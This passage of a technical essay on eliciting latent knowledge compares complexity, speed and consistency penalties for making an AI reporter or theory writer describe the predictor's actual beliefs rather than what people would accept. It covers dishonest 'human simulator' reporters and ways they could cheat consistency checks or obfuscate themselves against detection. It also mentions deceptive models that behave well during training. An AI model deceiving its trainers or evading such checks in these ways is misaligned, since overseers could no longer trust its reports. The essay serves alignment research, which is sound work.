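For the catalyst theories, the totals were 5,000 bits for B (the vapor), 6,000 for C (the higher yield with patches) and 10,000 for A (the higher yield alone). The code therefore favors B, which fits the readings no better than C but has a text 1,000 bits shorter. Under a prior proportional to 2^(−L), this difference makes B 2^1,000 times as probable as C.

Both parts of the code are necessary. If trainers penalized only the theory's length, A would win easily with its 400 bits. The amount of data also matters. With a tenth of the records, and a tenth of the unexplained bits, A would take 1,360 bits in total, B 1,850 and C 2,850. A would have the lowest total until the plant had collected about 18% of the full records. This is reasonable, because a few odd readings are weak grounds for giving up a well-supported belief. But the accepted theory can therefore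 score best even when the predictor has already learned, from data about vapors elsewhere, that it is wrong.

Penalizing the reporter's complexity gives the opposite result in the same plant. Suppose the predictor has also read the chemists' journals, and the simulator is 2,000 bits long while the translator is 30,000. Trainers who penalize the reporter get the simulator, which writes A, or C if they also check theories against the readings. Trainers who penalize the theory favor B, though both groups could say they penalize complexity.

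Trainers could also add the penalties together, counting the reporter's penalty once and adding a penalty for every theory it writes. If each case resembled the yield meter, the simulator's total would grow by 1,000 bits more than the translator's every time it wrote a C where the translator wrote a B. The simulator starts with a penalty 28,000 bits lower, so the totals would be equal after 28 cases, and the translator's would be lower from the 29th. The calculation assumes that one 30,000-bit translator can handle all the cases, which is doubtful if each field of science needs its own dictionary.

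Neither the two-part code nor the combined penalty depends on where a theory came from. A reporter could ignore the predictor's internal state and search for the theory with the lowest total. A program for that search might be short, though running it could take an enormous amount of computation. In the plant example, the reporter would write B, which happens to be the explanation the predictor relies on. If the predictor relied on a longer explanation, the search would produce a theory that the predictor doesn't use.

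### When the patched theory is shorter

B's lead over C depends on how many patches C needs. Suppose each patch takes 300 bits. The full records require seven patches, which together with A's 400 bits give C's 2,500. Now suppose the plant has no fan and runs under so few conditions that three patches are enough. C then takes 1,300 bits, while B still takes 1,500 to describe the vapor. If each leaves 3,500 bits unexplained as before, C totals 4,800 bits and B totals 5,000.

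The two-part code now favors C by a factor of 2^200, and whether C is honest depends on the predictor. If the predictor learned from other plants how vapors affect the meter and still computes that effect, the penalty favors a dishonest theory. But training may have pushed the predictor toward simplicity too, in which case it might keep a list of patches itself and C would be an honest report of a false belief. In both cases, the chemists would read that the catalyst works.

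More data would help only if it came from new conditions. A fourth effect would add 300 bits to C and nothing to B, so the penalty would again favor B, by 100 bits. Another year of data on the same three effects would leave C favored. A penalty on complexity is therefore most trustworthy where one cause has many different consequences, and least trustworthy where a few exceptions are enough to save the accepted view.

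Ontology mismatch can also reverse the order. B takes 1,500 bits only if the language already has the word "vapor". If the predictor's explanation used a concept that people lack, the theory would have to define it first, while C could still use familiar words. This is the same problem as in the translation counterexample, except that the extra length is in the text instead of the reporter. Writing the theory in the predictor's own terms would avoid the extra length, but people couldn't read it.

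### A parallel from human preferences

Simplicity has a similar difficulty when we infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behavior, or policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both p and R.

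Fit alone can't do it, because for any behavior and any reward function some planner connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the simplest pair is the right one, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. They construct three absurd pairs that reproduce the behavior perfectly:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person values exactly the actions they take, and always chooses the most valued action.
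- The person hates exactly the actions they take, and always chooses the most hated action.

Any correct pair must contain enough information to compute π, so no pair can be much shorter than π. Each absurd pair consists of π plus a few simple instructions, so it is very close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing the sign of the true reward function, and adjusting the planner to match, produces the same behavior with a pair of nearly the same length, so a simplicity prior doesn't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

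They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to include the strength of each bias and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language in their proofs, because one could devise a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. Changing languages alters every length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so a difference of 1,000 bits, like B's lead over C, could vanish in a different language.

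The yield meter's readings likewise combine what the reactor does with how the meter responds, and nobody observes either one separately. The theory "the yield is whatever the meter shows" is like the theory that a person values exactly what they do. Another theory, "the yield never changes, and the meter just behaves this way", is like the planner that ignores its reward function. Both theories add only a few words to a description of the readings, but being short doesn't make either more likely to be true.

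The parallel weakens once the chemists can run new tests. They can weigh the product. The vapor can also explain results elsewhere, such as a high reading beside an open bottle, which shortens the combined account of all the experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help, and their setting has no similar outside check on preferences. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about rationality that can't be derived from behavior. Their observer also can't see how the person reaches a decision, whereas the trainers of a theory writer have the predictor's internal state and could search it for a quantity that behaves like vapor.

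## The argument for penalizing computation time and its counterexamples

A complexity penalty is based on the number of bits needed to write a reporter down, regardless of how long the reporter takes to run. A very short program can run for years, so a penalty on running time may favor a different reporter. Christiano and colleagues treat this penalty as a separate proposal. They find a counterexample to it, but they say this counterexample leaves much more hope than any of their earlier ones.

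### Reusing the predictor's inference

The direct translator can determine whether the diamond is still on the pedestal by looking up what the predictor has already computed about the robber. The human simulator has to start from the footage, and answering even one simple question can require inference across the simulated person's entire model of the world.

The translator also takes time to run, and that time grows with the size of the predictor. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, which is slow even if reading each one is fast. If the simulator's running time stayed fixed, a large enough predictor would make the translator slower than the simulator, and the time penalty would fail just as the complexity penalty did.

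But the simulator's computation time isn't fixed. If a person operates the vault during training, the simulator has to do the best inference it can to catch the operator's tricks, and in a realistic model of the world, more computation can always improve inference. The translator uses the predictor's inference instead of repeating it. A bigger predictor does more inference, so it may save the translator more work.

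Christiano puts more hope in penalizing computation time than in penalizing complexity. He argues that reusing the predictor's work could make the translator shorter as well as faster, but the saving in length can't exceed the length of the human model, however large the predictor becomes. The saving in time can be up to all the computing spent on inference in the human model, which increases as computers get bigger. With the earlier invented figures, the saving in length is at most 100,000 bits. If the simulator spends a billion steps on an answer today and a trillion on a later machine, the possible saving in time rises a thousandfold.

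He also thinks trainers can use a lot of computing on each training example, because ruling out the bad reporters shouldn't take many examples. But he doesn't regard the two penalties as different in kind, because people who have learned more from AI assistants would take more bits to describe, so the simulator's length could grow somewhat too.

### Length and time in one measure

Theorists have a standard way to combine length and time. Levin's measure, Kt, is

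Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) }

where p is a program that outputs x, |p| is its length in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. A speed prior is a probability distribution that gives little weight to whatever takes long to compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, defined a variant based on Kt:

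S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

The sum covers every program that outputs x. Doubling a program's running time or adding one bit to its length halves its contribution. Strings that no program can output within t steps together get at most 1/t of the probability. Schmidhuber's version is the same up to a constant factor, except that each added bit quarters a program's contribution.

In the last section's invented example of a predictor that had read about people, the translator took 30,000 bits and the simulator 2,000. Suppose that the translator needs 10 million steps for an answer and the simulator a billion. The logarithms are about 23 and 30, so

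translator: 30,000 + 23 = 30,023

simulator: 2,000 + 30 = 2,030

The translator gains less than seven bits from being a hundred times faster. The simulator would have to run 2^28,000 times as long as the translator to cancel the difference in length. A speed prior of this kind is therefore still mostly a simplicity prior when the lengths differ by thousands of bits.

Christiano and colleagues add a fixed multiple of the running time, rather than its logarithm, to the reporter's error, so trainers can make a billion steps count as much as they like. In their pseudocode, the program reads a clock before and after the reporter answers. They point out that this works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs. An ordinary network performs the same operations for every question, so trainers would need an architecture that can stop early. Trainers couldn't use the exact priors instead,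 because Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm computes either one in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length).

### When translation takes longer

Christiano and colleagues work through an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor uses these rules to track individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift diagonally.

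The translator checks whether an object is in a given place by comparing the cells there with the object's pattern, which takes a million comparisons for an object that fills a block. The simulator has a single count for the whole block. It still has to find histories of the world that fit the counts, but Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations get coarser as the objects get larger, so this work grows more slowly than the number of cells. Once the objects are large enough, the translator is slower even though it does no inference of its own.

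The penalty therefore needs training questions that force the simulator into hard inference. Nobody can feasibly recover a message from a well-encrypted text, for instance, but the predictor probably can't either, so neither reporter could answer the question and the translator would have no advantage. A useful question has to be hard for anyone reasoning from the footage, and the predictor must already have solved it. The trainers also need to know the answer, perhaps because one of them set up the trick.

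The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to its 2022 contest to assume that questions that are hard for the simulator are difficult to find. Under the rules, a single human concept may depend on a constant fraction of an arbitrarily large predictor, which makes translation arbitrarily slow. The simulator can also match the translator's answers with easy inference, and a person asking questions can't think of any that would be hard for it. The rules still allowed that whoever designs the training method might find a trick for generating hard questions.

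How much the translator has to compute also depends on what counts as the predictor's knowledge. Abram Demski, one of the prize winners in the Alignment Research Center's contest, distinguishes three levels of difficulty:

- Level 3 includes everything that anyone could infer from the predictor's activity. If the predictor represents how a row of dominoes stands, the reporter has to work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never did.
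- Level 2 includes only what a program could extract from the predictor at a limited cost. Demski measures the cost as the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, the same sum as in Kt. Someone who owns a book describing a fast sorting method knows the method in this sense, but someone with an encrypted copy doesn't.
- Level 1 includes only what the predictor knows that it knows. Suppose someone believes that water is made of tiny demons, but all their predictions agree with chemistry. They have the chemistry at level 2 but not at level 1.

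At level 3, the translator must do a lot of new inference, so it loses much of the advantage that the time penalty is supposed to reward. Level 2 suits the penalty better because it leaves out whatever would take too long to extract. But a program that runs quickly can still be very hard for training to find. Demski has no formal definition of level 1, but he hopes it would also limit how hard the program is to find. In the yield-meter example, a predictor that computes a quantity behaving like vapor could have theory B at level 2 even if it doesn't also represent that quantity as a cause.

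### Reporters that stop early

Christiano and colleagues try to strengthen the penalty by including the predictor's computation. The reporter can select which of the predictor's results to read, and the penalty covers all the computation that produced them. It also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and recomputing everything else. In the theft behind the painted screen, the translator needs the predictor's computation only up to the point where it determines that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator needs more of it, because it must know whether anything will reveal the theft, and the screen rips only later.

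This penalty rewards any reporter that stops early, including one that does so for a bad reason. Suppose a robber first hacks the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the hack, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. An honest reporter has to keep computing to find out. A reporter that stops when it can show *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will believe so can immediately answer that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it.

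Such a reporter mixes translation with guesses about what people will believe, using whichever is quicker. Another contest proposal compresses the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The Alignment Research Center thinks the best compressor would also mix methods, using something like translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

Christiano and colleagues still see promise in this result, because a mixed reporter must do at least some direct translation, and finding any training method that produces translation may be the hardest part of the problem. If trainers knew which shortcuts the reporter used, they could search for a translator that scores well alongside those shortcuts and then remove the shortcuts, but they usually won't know. The proposed alternative is for a person with AI assistants to do the reporter's job, using translations and shortcuts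 found by training. When people want honest answers, this person would use only what helps to answer honestly. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this plan below 50%, and the person might also need more computation than a network that uses the shortcuts directly.

### What a stronger penalty selects

Hubinger is more skeptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. In his view, the translator has to save more time or error per bit of added description than any other rule for turning the predictor's state into answers, so being faster than the simulator isn't enough. Strengthening the penalty on computation time doesn't guarantee this, because a strong enough penalty selects a lookup table, which stores the training answers and is useless for any other question. Trainers can exclude the table by also penalizing description length, but that excludes the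 translator too if translation takes a long enough description.

The next table uses invented figures to compare four reporters that all fit the training answers. Each entry is a reporter's length plus its time penalty, in bits. The translator and the simulator have the lengths and times given above. The mixed reporter is 8,000 bits long and runs for 50 million steps. The lookup table stores 10,000 answers at 100 bits each, a million bits in all, and finds an answer in 1,000 steps.

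| Time penalty | Human simulator | Mixed reporter | Direct translator | Lookup table | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per million steps | 3,000 | 8,050 | 30,010 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |
| 1 bit per 10,000 steps | 102,000 | 13,000 | 31,000 | 1,000,000 | Mixed reporter |
| 1 bit per 1,000 steps | 1,002,000 | 58,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,001 | Translator |
| 1 bit per 10 steps | 100,002,000 | 5,008,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,000,100 | Lookup table |

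At a penalty of 1 bit per 10,000 steps, the translator scores much better than the simulator but worse than the mixed reporter. Replacing the simulator with the mixed reporter adds 6,000 bits and saves 950 million steps, or about 158,000 steps per bit. Replacing the mixed reporter with the translator adds another 22,000 bits and saves only 40 million steps, or about 1,800 per bit. Trainers who knew these figures could choose a penalty that favors the translator, but they would need to know the translator's length before finding it. If a severe ontology mismatch made the translator 1.1 million bits long, the lookup table would be shorter and faster, and no penalty rate would select the translator. A larger training set would help by making the table longer, but it wouldn't remove the mixed reporter.

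Hubinger reports finding many terms that, when added to a simplicity prior, help the translator more than the simulator. None works without the simplicity prior, so none solves the problem if translation can be arbitrarily long. He thinks penalizing circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute the answer, might avoid this problem. Circuit size reflects both length and computation, so trainers don't have to choose how to weigh one against the other. He doesn't know whether its built-in weighting would favor the translator, but he has no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

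A commenter on his post suggests penalizing the time a signal takes to travel along a wire. A huge table would then be slow because its entries couldn't all be close to the reader. The space a signal can reach grows with the cube of the time, so a billion entries would take about a thousand times as long to reach as one. The reply was that this is basically a penalty on circuit size.

The evidence from trained networks is indirect. In double descent, performance on new data gets worse as a network grows to the size where it just fits its training data, then improves as the network grows further. If size roughly measures running time, as Hubinger assumes, the fastest network that fits would be one of the worst. Another commenter objects that these experiments vary a network's width, which hardly changes its speed. Hubinger notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can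 perform equally well, so a penalty on depth may do little harm. He thinks favoring speed probably makes systems safer overall, but it could make them less capable.

### A theory that people use many times

Christiano et al. and Hubinger discuss reporters that answer questions, but a theory writer writes a theory once, and people can then use it as often as they like. To see whether the translator keeps its advantage, suppose the chemists have 1,000 questions about the yield meter. At the speeds above, a simulator that answers them separately takes 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^12 steps, and a translator takes 1,000 × 10^7 = 10^10.

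If the reporter writes a theory instead, the simulator doesn't have to repeat its inference for each question. The translator's task becomes harder, because the predictor's state for a single reading shows only what the vapor is doing at that moment, while a theory has to describe how vapor behaves in general. Suppose the translator has to inspect the predictor's state for 1,000 readings, at 10^7 steps each. Writing theory B then takes 10^10 steps, as many as answering all the questions did.

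The simulator's time depends on what the chemists already believe. If they have no explanation for readings like these, the simulator might have to do one long search instead of a thousand shorter inferences, trying a million candidate theories and spending a million steps comparing each with the records. That would take 10^12 steps, so the translator would still be a hundred times faster.

Now suppose the chemists already have 1,000 standard explanations, one of which is theory A, that the catalyst raises the yield. Comparing all of them with the records takes 10^9 steps. Theory A is the one the chemists would most readily accept, but it needs seven patches. If the simulator tries 1,000 candidates for each patch, at a million steps per candidate, finding the patches takes another 7 × 10^9 steps.

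| Task | Direct translator | Human simulator | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1,000 questions separately | 10^10 steps | 10^12 steps | Translator |
| Write a theory with no accepted one to start from | 10^10 | 10^12 | Translator |
| Write a theory by patching an accepted one | 10^10 | 8 × 10^9 | Simulator |

In the last row, the time penalty favors the simulator, which writes C. Each further patch would add 10^9 steps, so the translator would be faster if A needed ten patches or more. If nobody compared the theory with the readings, the simulator could write A without these comparisons.

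Hubinger describes a similar effect of memory on deceptive models, which behave well in training to pursue some other goal later. Such a model can store the conclusion that behaving well serves its goal and look it up instead of working it out each time, so it may not run much more slowly than an honest model. The simulator can likewise look up accepted theories. Scientists did the long search for them years ago, so the penalty counts only the time the simulator takes to retrieve a theory and adjust it.

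The translator can store its work too. Once it has found the variables that the predictor uses for vapor, it might need only 10 readings from a second plant, which would take 10^8 steps. If the simulator has to find seven new patches for that plant, the translator takes 1.01 × 10^10 steps for the two plants and the simulator takes 1.5 × 10^10. But if the second plant shows the same seven effects, the simulator can reuse its patches and still take fewer steps in total. Reuse is therefore most likely to favor the translator when the predictor applies the same concepts to many problems and the accepted theory needs different repairs for each.

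Penalizing computation time may also fail if the theory writer searches for its own methods. Hubinger argues that the fastest way to search for an algorithm usually finds one that is easy to reach, and so likely to be simple, rather than the fastest one. The search inside the theory writer may therefore favor simplicity even if trainers penalize time, and it could select the simulator for the same reasons that the complexity penalty failed.

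### Penalizing the time a theory takes to use

Trainers could penalize the theory's running time instead of the reporter's. Suppose B needs 2^20 steps, about a million, to predict a reading, because it has to calculate how the vapor spreads. C only has to apply its patches, which takes 2^4 = 16 steps. Both leave the same amount of data unexplained, so the comparison needs only their lengths and times:

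B: 1,500 + 20 = 1,520

C: 2,500 + 4 = 2,504

This sum, which Kt uses, favors B. But a penalty of one bit for every 1,000 steps adds about 1,049 bits to B and almost nothing to C. B's total becomes 2,549 bits and C's becomes 2,500, so the penalty favors C. These totals include the computation for a single prediction. If the trainers penalized the computation for every prediction people made with the theory, C's advantage would grow with each prediction.

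Hubinger illustrates this problem with a hypothetical system that learns to predict spheres bouncing around in a box. During training, most of the spheres hit only their near neighbors. The simplest theory covers collisions between any two spheres. A faster one checks only neighbors, and it fails when the spheres start to mix. More varied training would help, but people want theories partly to learn what happens in conditions they haven't tried.

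Quantum mechanics is an extreme case because its laws fit on a page, but simulating them takes an enormous amount of computing. Hubinger concludes that a simplicity prior predicts modern physics much better than a speed prior. He thinks speed may be a better guide to things that had to save energy, such as brains. Penalizing a theory's running time might therefore suit some parts of biology, but in fundamental physics it would count against the best theories people have.

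## Consistency checks and penalties aimed at the human simulator

Penalties on length and computation time apply to every reporter. Other proposals try to detect something that only a human simulator does. Most rely on the simulator reasoning backward from the predicted footage, whereas the direct translator reads off the events that produced it.

### Checking answers against one another

A human simulator answers each case separately with whatever a person would find most convincing, so its answers to different cases may not be consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues suggest running the predictor on many inputs and looking for patterns that would make people suspicious.

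Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalizing abrupt changes in answers between similar worlds. For example, a robber might put up a screen showing the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until the tenth screen goes up between two camera frames. The translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts. The simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, and trainers could penalize that jump. But they need to know which worlds are similar, and the predictor's internal state may not show this. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" hardly changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes.

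Christiano and colleagues also give a numerical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, which it does 1% of the time. In another 1% of cases, the vault tampers with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans have a feature X that looks harmless but can eventually corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. The predictor has learned that X raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can notice X, but they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

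When X is present, the predictor forecasts safe-looking footage about half the time. The simulator then reasons, as a person would, that the vault either stopped the robber or tampered, and that the two are equally likely.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |

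In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. Honest answers could show a weaker version of this pattern, because a real vault might have the resources for only one of the two.

Trainers can pick at random which cases to check against each other, so that the reporter has no information about which other answers its own must agree with. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A verifier with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two must give consistent answers without seeing each other's questions. If giving consistent false answers is hard enough, honesty may be the easiest way to pass.

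### How a dishonest reporter can stay consistent

Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat the checks, because otherwise the checks would determine the truth on their own. People normally need something more to choose among consistent stories, such as the assumption that simple models that have worked before will keep working.

Their cheater starts from the simulator's answers, finds correlations that would look suspicious, and counteracts them without changing the predicted footage. Choosing the direction of each correction requires information about where people's probabilities are wrong. Running the whole predictor to get it would be slow, but a model slightly better than a person's might be enough. If a person's model has size N, the cheater's might have size 2N and the predictor's 10^12 × N.

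One objection is that a model of size 2N would miss nearly everything that separates the predictor from a person, so the checks would catch the cheater on any trick it didn't understand either. The reply is that the most suspicious correlations come from people's largest errors, which even a slightly better model would probably notice, so the cheater could do a little worse on the checks and make up for it in speed. Nobody has settled this with a concrete check.

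The human simulator might even look more consistent than the translator, because people's beliefs contain systematic errors and honest answers will sometimes violate expectations based on those errors. Christiano and colleagues have little idea whether this problem defeats consistency checks. They also think their case against the checks is far from conclusive, and that some check might require much less computation from the translator than from the simulator.

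A proposal called the consistent circuit prior combines the checks with a penalty on circuit size. As long as honest answers pass the checks, requiring consistency can only hurt the simulator, which now needs a story about the things people get wrong as well as a model of people. But the story doesn't have to be true, so a reporter can imitate people wherever they would know the answer and use the smallest consistent story for everything else. In the earlier invented example, the translator's length was 30,000 and the simulator's was 2,000. If those were circuit sizes, the story would have to add more than 28,000 before the penalty favored the translator.

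Trainers could instead build many reporters and select those that agree. The Alignment Research Center objects that if training favors simulators, most of the reporters will be simulators and will agree with one another. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, would distrust any plan if even one reporter in a varied group describes tampering. They warn that this stops working if training has rewarded any reporter for raising alarms or for being different. If 99 theory writers wrote C (the catalyst raises the yield, with patches) and one wrote B (vapor makes the meter read high), chemists following the same policy would test B.

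### Consistency in trained language models

Contrast-consistent search is a method for finding what a language model knows without any labeled answers. A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's internal state after "Are cats mammals? Yes" and again after "Are cats mammals? No", and assigns each a probability. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

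The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can get a perfect score. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 according to any rule, and set p(yes) = h(q) and p(no) = 1 − h(q). The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The rule could be "a person would answer yes" just as well as "the answer is yes", so a human simulator can also get a perfect score.

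The theorem doesn't predict which rule training will find. In an experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, Farquhar and colleagues added to each movie review a statement of whether a character called Alice thought it was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%.

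Agreement between a statement and its negation is about the weakest consistency check. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including some that train on easy questions with known answers. No method was reliable when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Combining several probes, or combining labeled and unlabeled methods, helped only partly. The tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the failure rates may not apply to stronger systems, but the theorem doesn't depend on a model's size.

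People's answers can be perfectly consistent and still not much better than chance. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a task in which people had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. The only consistency rule was that they could not choose both A over B and B over A. People always followed this rule, but their answers were correct for only about 60% of the test pairs.

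### A coherent false theory of the yield meter

A theory has to satisfy many more constraints than a pair of yes-or-no answers, because its laws must agree with one another and with every prediction that follows from them. To see how much this helps, suppose that the meter's reading rises by 10 kilograms per hour when the catalyst arrives. Three changes are unobserved: y in the true yield, e in the meter's error, and w in the waste leaving the reactor. The supply of raw material stays the same, so two laws apply:

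reading: y + e = 10

conservation of mass: y + w = 0

| Theory | Yield (y) | Meter error (e) | Waste (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: vapor affects the meter | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C: the catalyst works | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories satisfy both laws. The chemists could question C indefinitely about the yield, the meter and the waste and get consistent answers. A theory that put the yield at 5, halfway between the other two, would also give consistent answers, because two equations with three unknowns leave one quantity free. Adding more laws doesn't help if each introduces another quantity that nobody measures.

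A law does help if it predicts something the plant measures. Suppose the reaction gives off 2 kilowatts of heat for each extra kilogram per hour, and the thermometers show no extra heat. Then 2y = 0, which contradicts C unless C adds that something carries away 20 kilowatts unseen. This patch makes C consistent again but, at the invented rate used earlier, 300 bits longer. A consistency check alone therefore doesn't reject C, but if it is combined with a complexity penalty, the penalty on C grows each time somebody measures a consequence of its false claim.

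In one respect a theory is easier to fake than a set of answers, because its writer can check the whole text for consistency before anyone reads it. Trainers could remove this advantage by running the theory writer separately on the meter, the air in the building and the catalyst's storage tank, then comparing the three theories. A simulator might write C for the meter but describe vapor in the air, where chemists already expect fumes. The chemists could then infer that the vapor would reach the meter.

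Human simulators can also agree without communicating if they all work from the same textbooks. Accepted science is fairly coherent across fields, so theories that people would accept tend to fit together. I expect comparisons across domains to catch improvised repairs like C's more often than errors found throughout a science.

Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about a different approach, which examines why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own variables are related in the way people expect, while a simulator's are consistent because it searched for a consistent story. In the plant example, B's consequences agree because one quantity in the predictor spreads from the catalyst to the meter, while C's agree because the theory writer adjusted its patches to make them agree. This difference could distinguish B from C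 even when all their predictions match. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a "reason", so there is no algorithm yet to look for flaws in.

### Reporters that would fit any predictor

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and that check would be meaningless for a predictor that used those variables for something else. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing reporters that work with many predictors.

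They justify this by treating the reporter as a partial description of the predictor. A dictionary that matches human concepts to the predictor's variables also constrains what those variables can be. One can therefore add the reporter's length to the number of bits needed to specify the predictor given the reporter. The next table uses the invented predictor from earlier, with 100,000 bits describing people and 900,000 describing everything else, and a translator made longer by a severe ontology mismatch.

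| Reporter | Length | Bits of the predictor left open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| Simulator using the predictor's model of people | 2,000 | 900,000 | 902,000 |
| Simulator that has memorized the rest of the predictor | 902,000 | 0 | 902,000 |

The memorizing simulator compares the predictor with its stored copy and outputs nonsense if they differ, so it works with only one predictor. This gives it no advantage in the table, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a huge predictor can have a very short description. For example, a model of physics may apply the same few laws to every atom. If everything except people took only 20,000 bits to describe, the memorizing simulator would total 22,000 bits and beat the translator.

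The original formula estimates the open bits by subtracting the length of the shortest predictor that works with the reporter. A simulator can also lower its total more simply, by working only with predictors at least as long as the real one. Storing that length takes only about 20 bits, and the total falls from 902,000 to 2,020. The fix is to measure how improbable the actual predictor is among all those that work with the reporter. A program's length reveals very little about the program, so the trick then gains almost nothing.

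The zero in the translator's row assumes that its dictionary covers the whole predictor, while a theory of one meter covers only a small part. But the same idea can be applied to the theory's text by measuring how much the text shortens a description of the part of the predictor that forecasts the meter. Say that part takes 4,000 bits to describe from scratch, 1,000 for someone who has read B, and 3,800 for someone who has read C. Adding the theories' own lengths gives 2,500 bits for B and 6,300 for C. Unlike a comparison with the meter's readings, this measure depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts, as a test of honesty must. It would not help if the predictor's concepts were so foreign that neither text shortened the description.

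### Limiting what the reporter can read

The earlier penalty on the predictor's computation discourages the reporter from using "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late, such as the footage. The penalty fails in the hacked camera case, but contest entrants tried other ways of keeping the footage from the reporter. One was to train a second model to reconstruct the footage from whatever the reporter had read, and to penalize the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. As long as the reporter can choose what to read, it can still exploit cases where predicting what people will believe takes less information than determining what is true.

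Trainers could fix which variables the reporter may read for each question. This fails if the predictor keeps a running list of facts, because a fact's place in the list then depends on what the predictor recorded earlier. They could instead give each reporter a random sample of variables and hope that some samples allow translation but not simulation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 variables, simulation needs 10 others, and each sample includes 99% of all variables. Only about one sample in 23,000 (0.99^1,000) allows translation, and 90% of those (0.99^10) also allow simulation.

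Theories raise a problem for the downstream penalty that the vault doesn't. The vault's footage is a forecast, so trainers can hide it by restricting access to the predictor. The meter's readings are already in the plant's records, which a theory writer would normally see. A simulator could work from those records, ignore the predictor and avoid the penalty. The penalty therefore suits theories about experiments nobody has run yet, or a theory writer without access to the records.

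### Reporters that help to predict people

A human simulator either contains a model of people or can locate one, so its internal state should help predict what people do. Some entrants proposed training a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal state, and penalizing the reporter if the second model did well. The behavior has to be something other than the training answers, such as how unsure people say they are, because a good reporter also matches the training answers.

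The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but computes them in a form that nobody can adapt to another task. Many researchers find it plausible that indistinguishability obfuscation could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code would be useful only for running it. Simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat each of the proposals. It makes the simulator longer and slower, but a simulator that starts out much shorter and faster than the translator can remain so. The same trick defeats a stricter version of the many-predictors penalty that also applies to reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors.

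When an AI writes theories, the penalty also affects the honest translator, because explaining B to chemists requires knowing what their words mean and which steps they will find hard to follow. Trainers could penalize only the knowledge that helps predict which theories chemists accept, but knowing what chemists find clear probably helps predict that too.

### Answers that vary with the predictor's state

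Because a human simulator can't distinguish histories with identical footage, trainers could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

A simulator can collect this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the result of a random draw. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think the diamond 95% likely to be safe. The simulator uses digits from the predictor's state to draw one possible world, with a 5% chance of drawing a theft, and answers as though that world were real. Its answers now vary with the predictor's state, but it is no more likely to answer "stolen" when the diamond has actually been stolen. A theory writer could draw explanations this way too, and would occasionally write B by luck.

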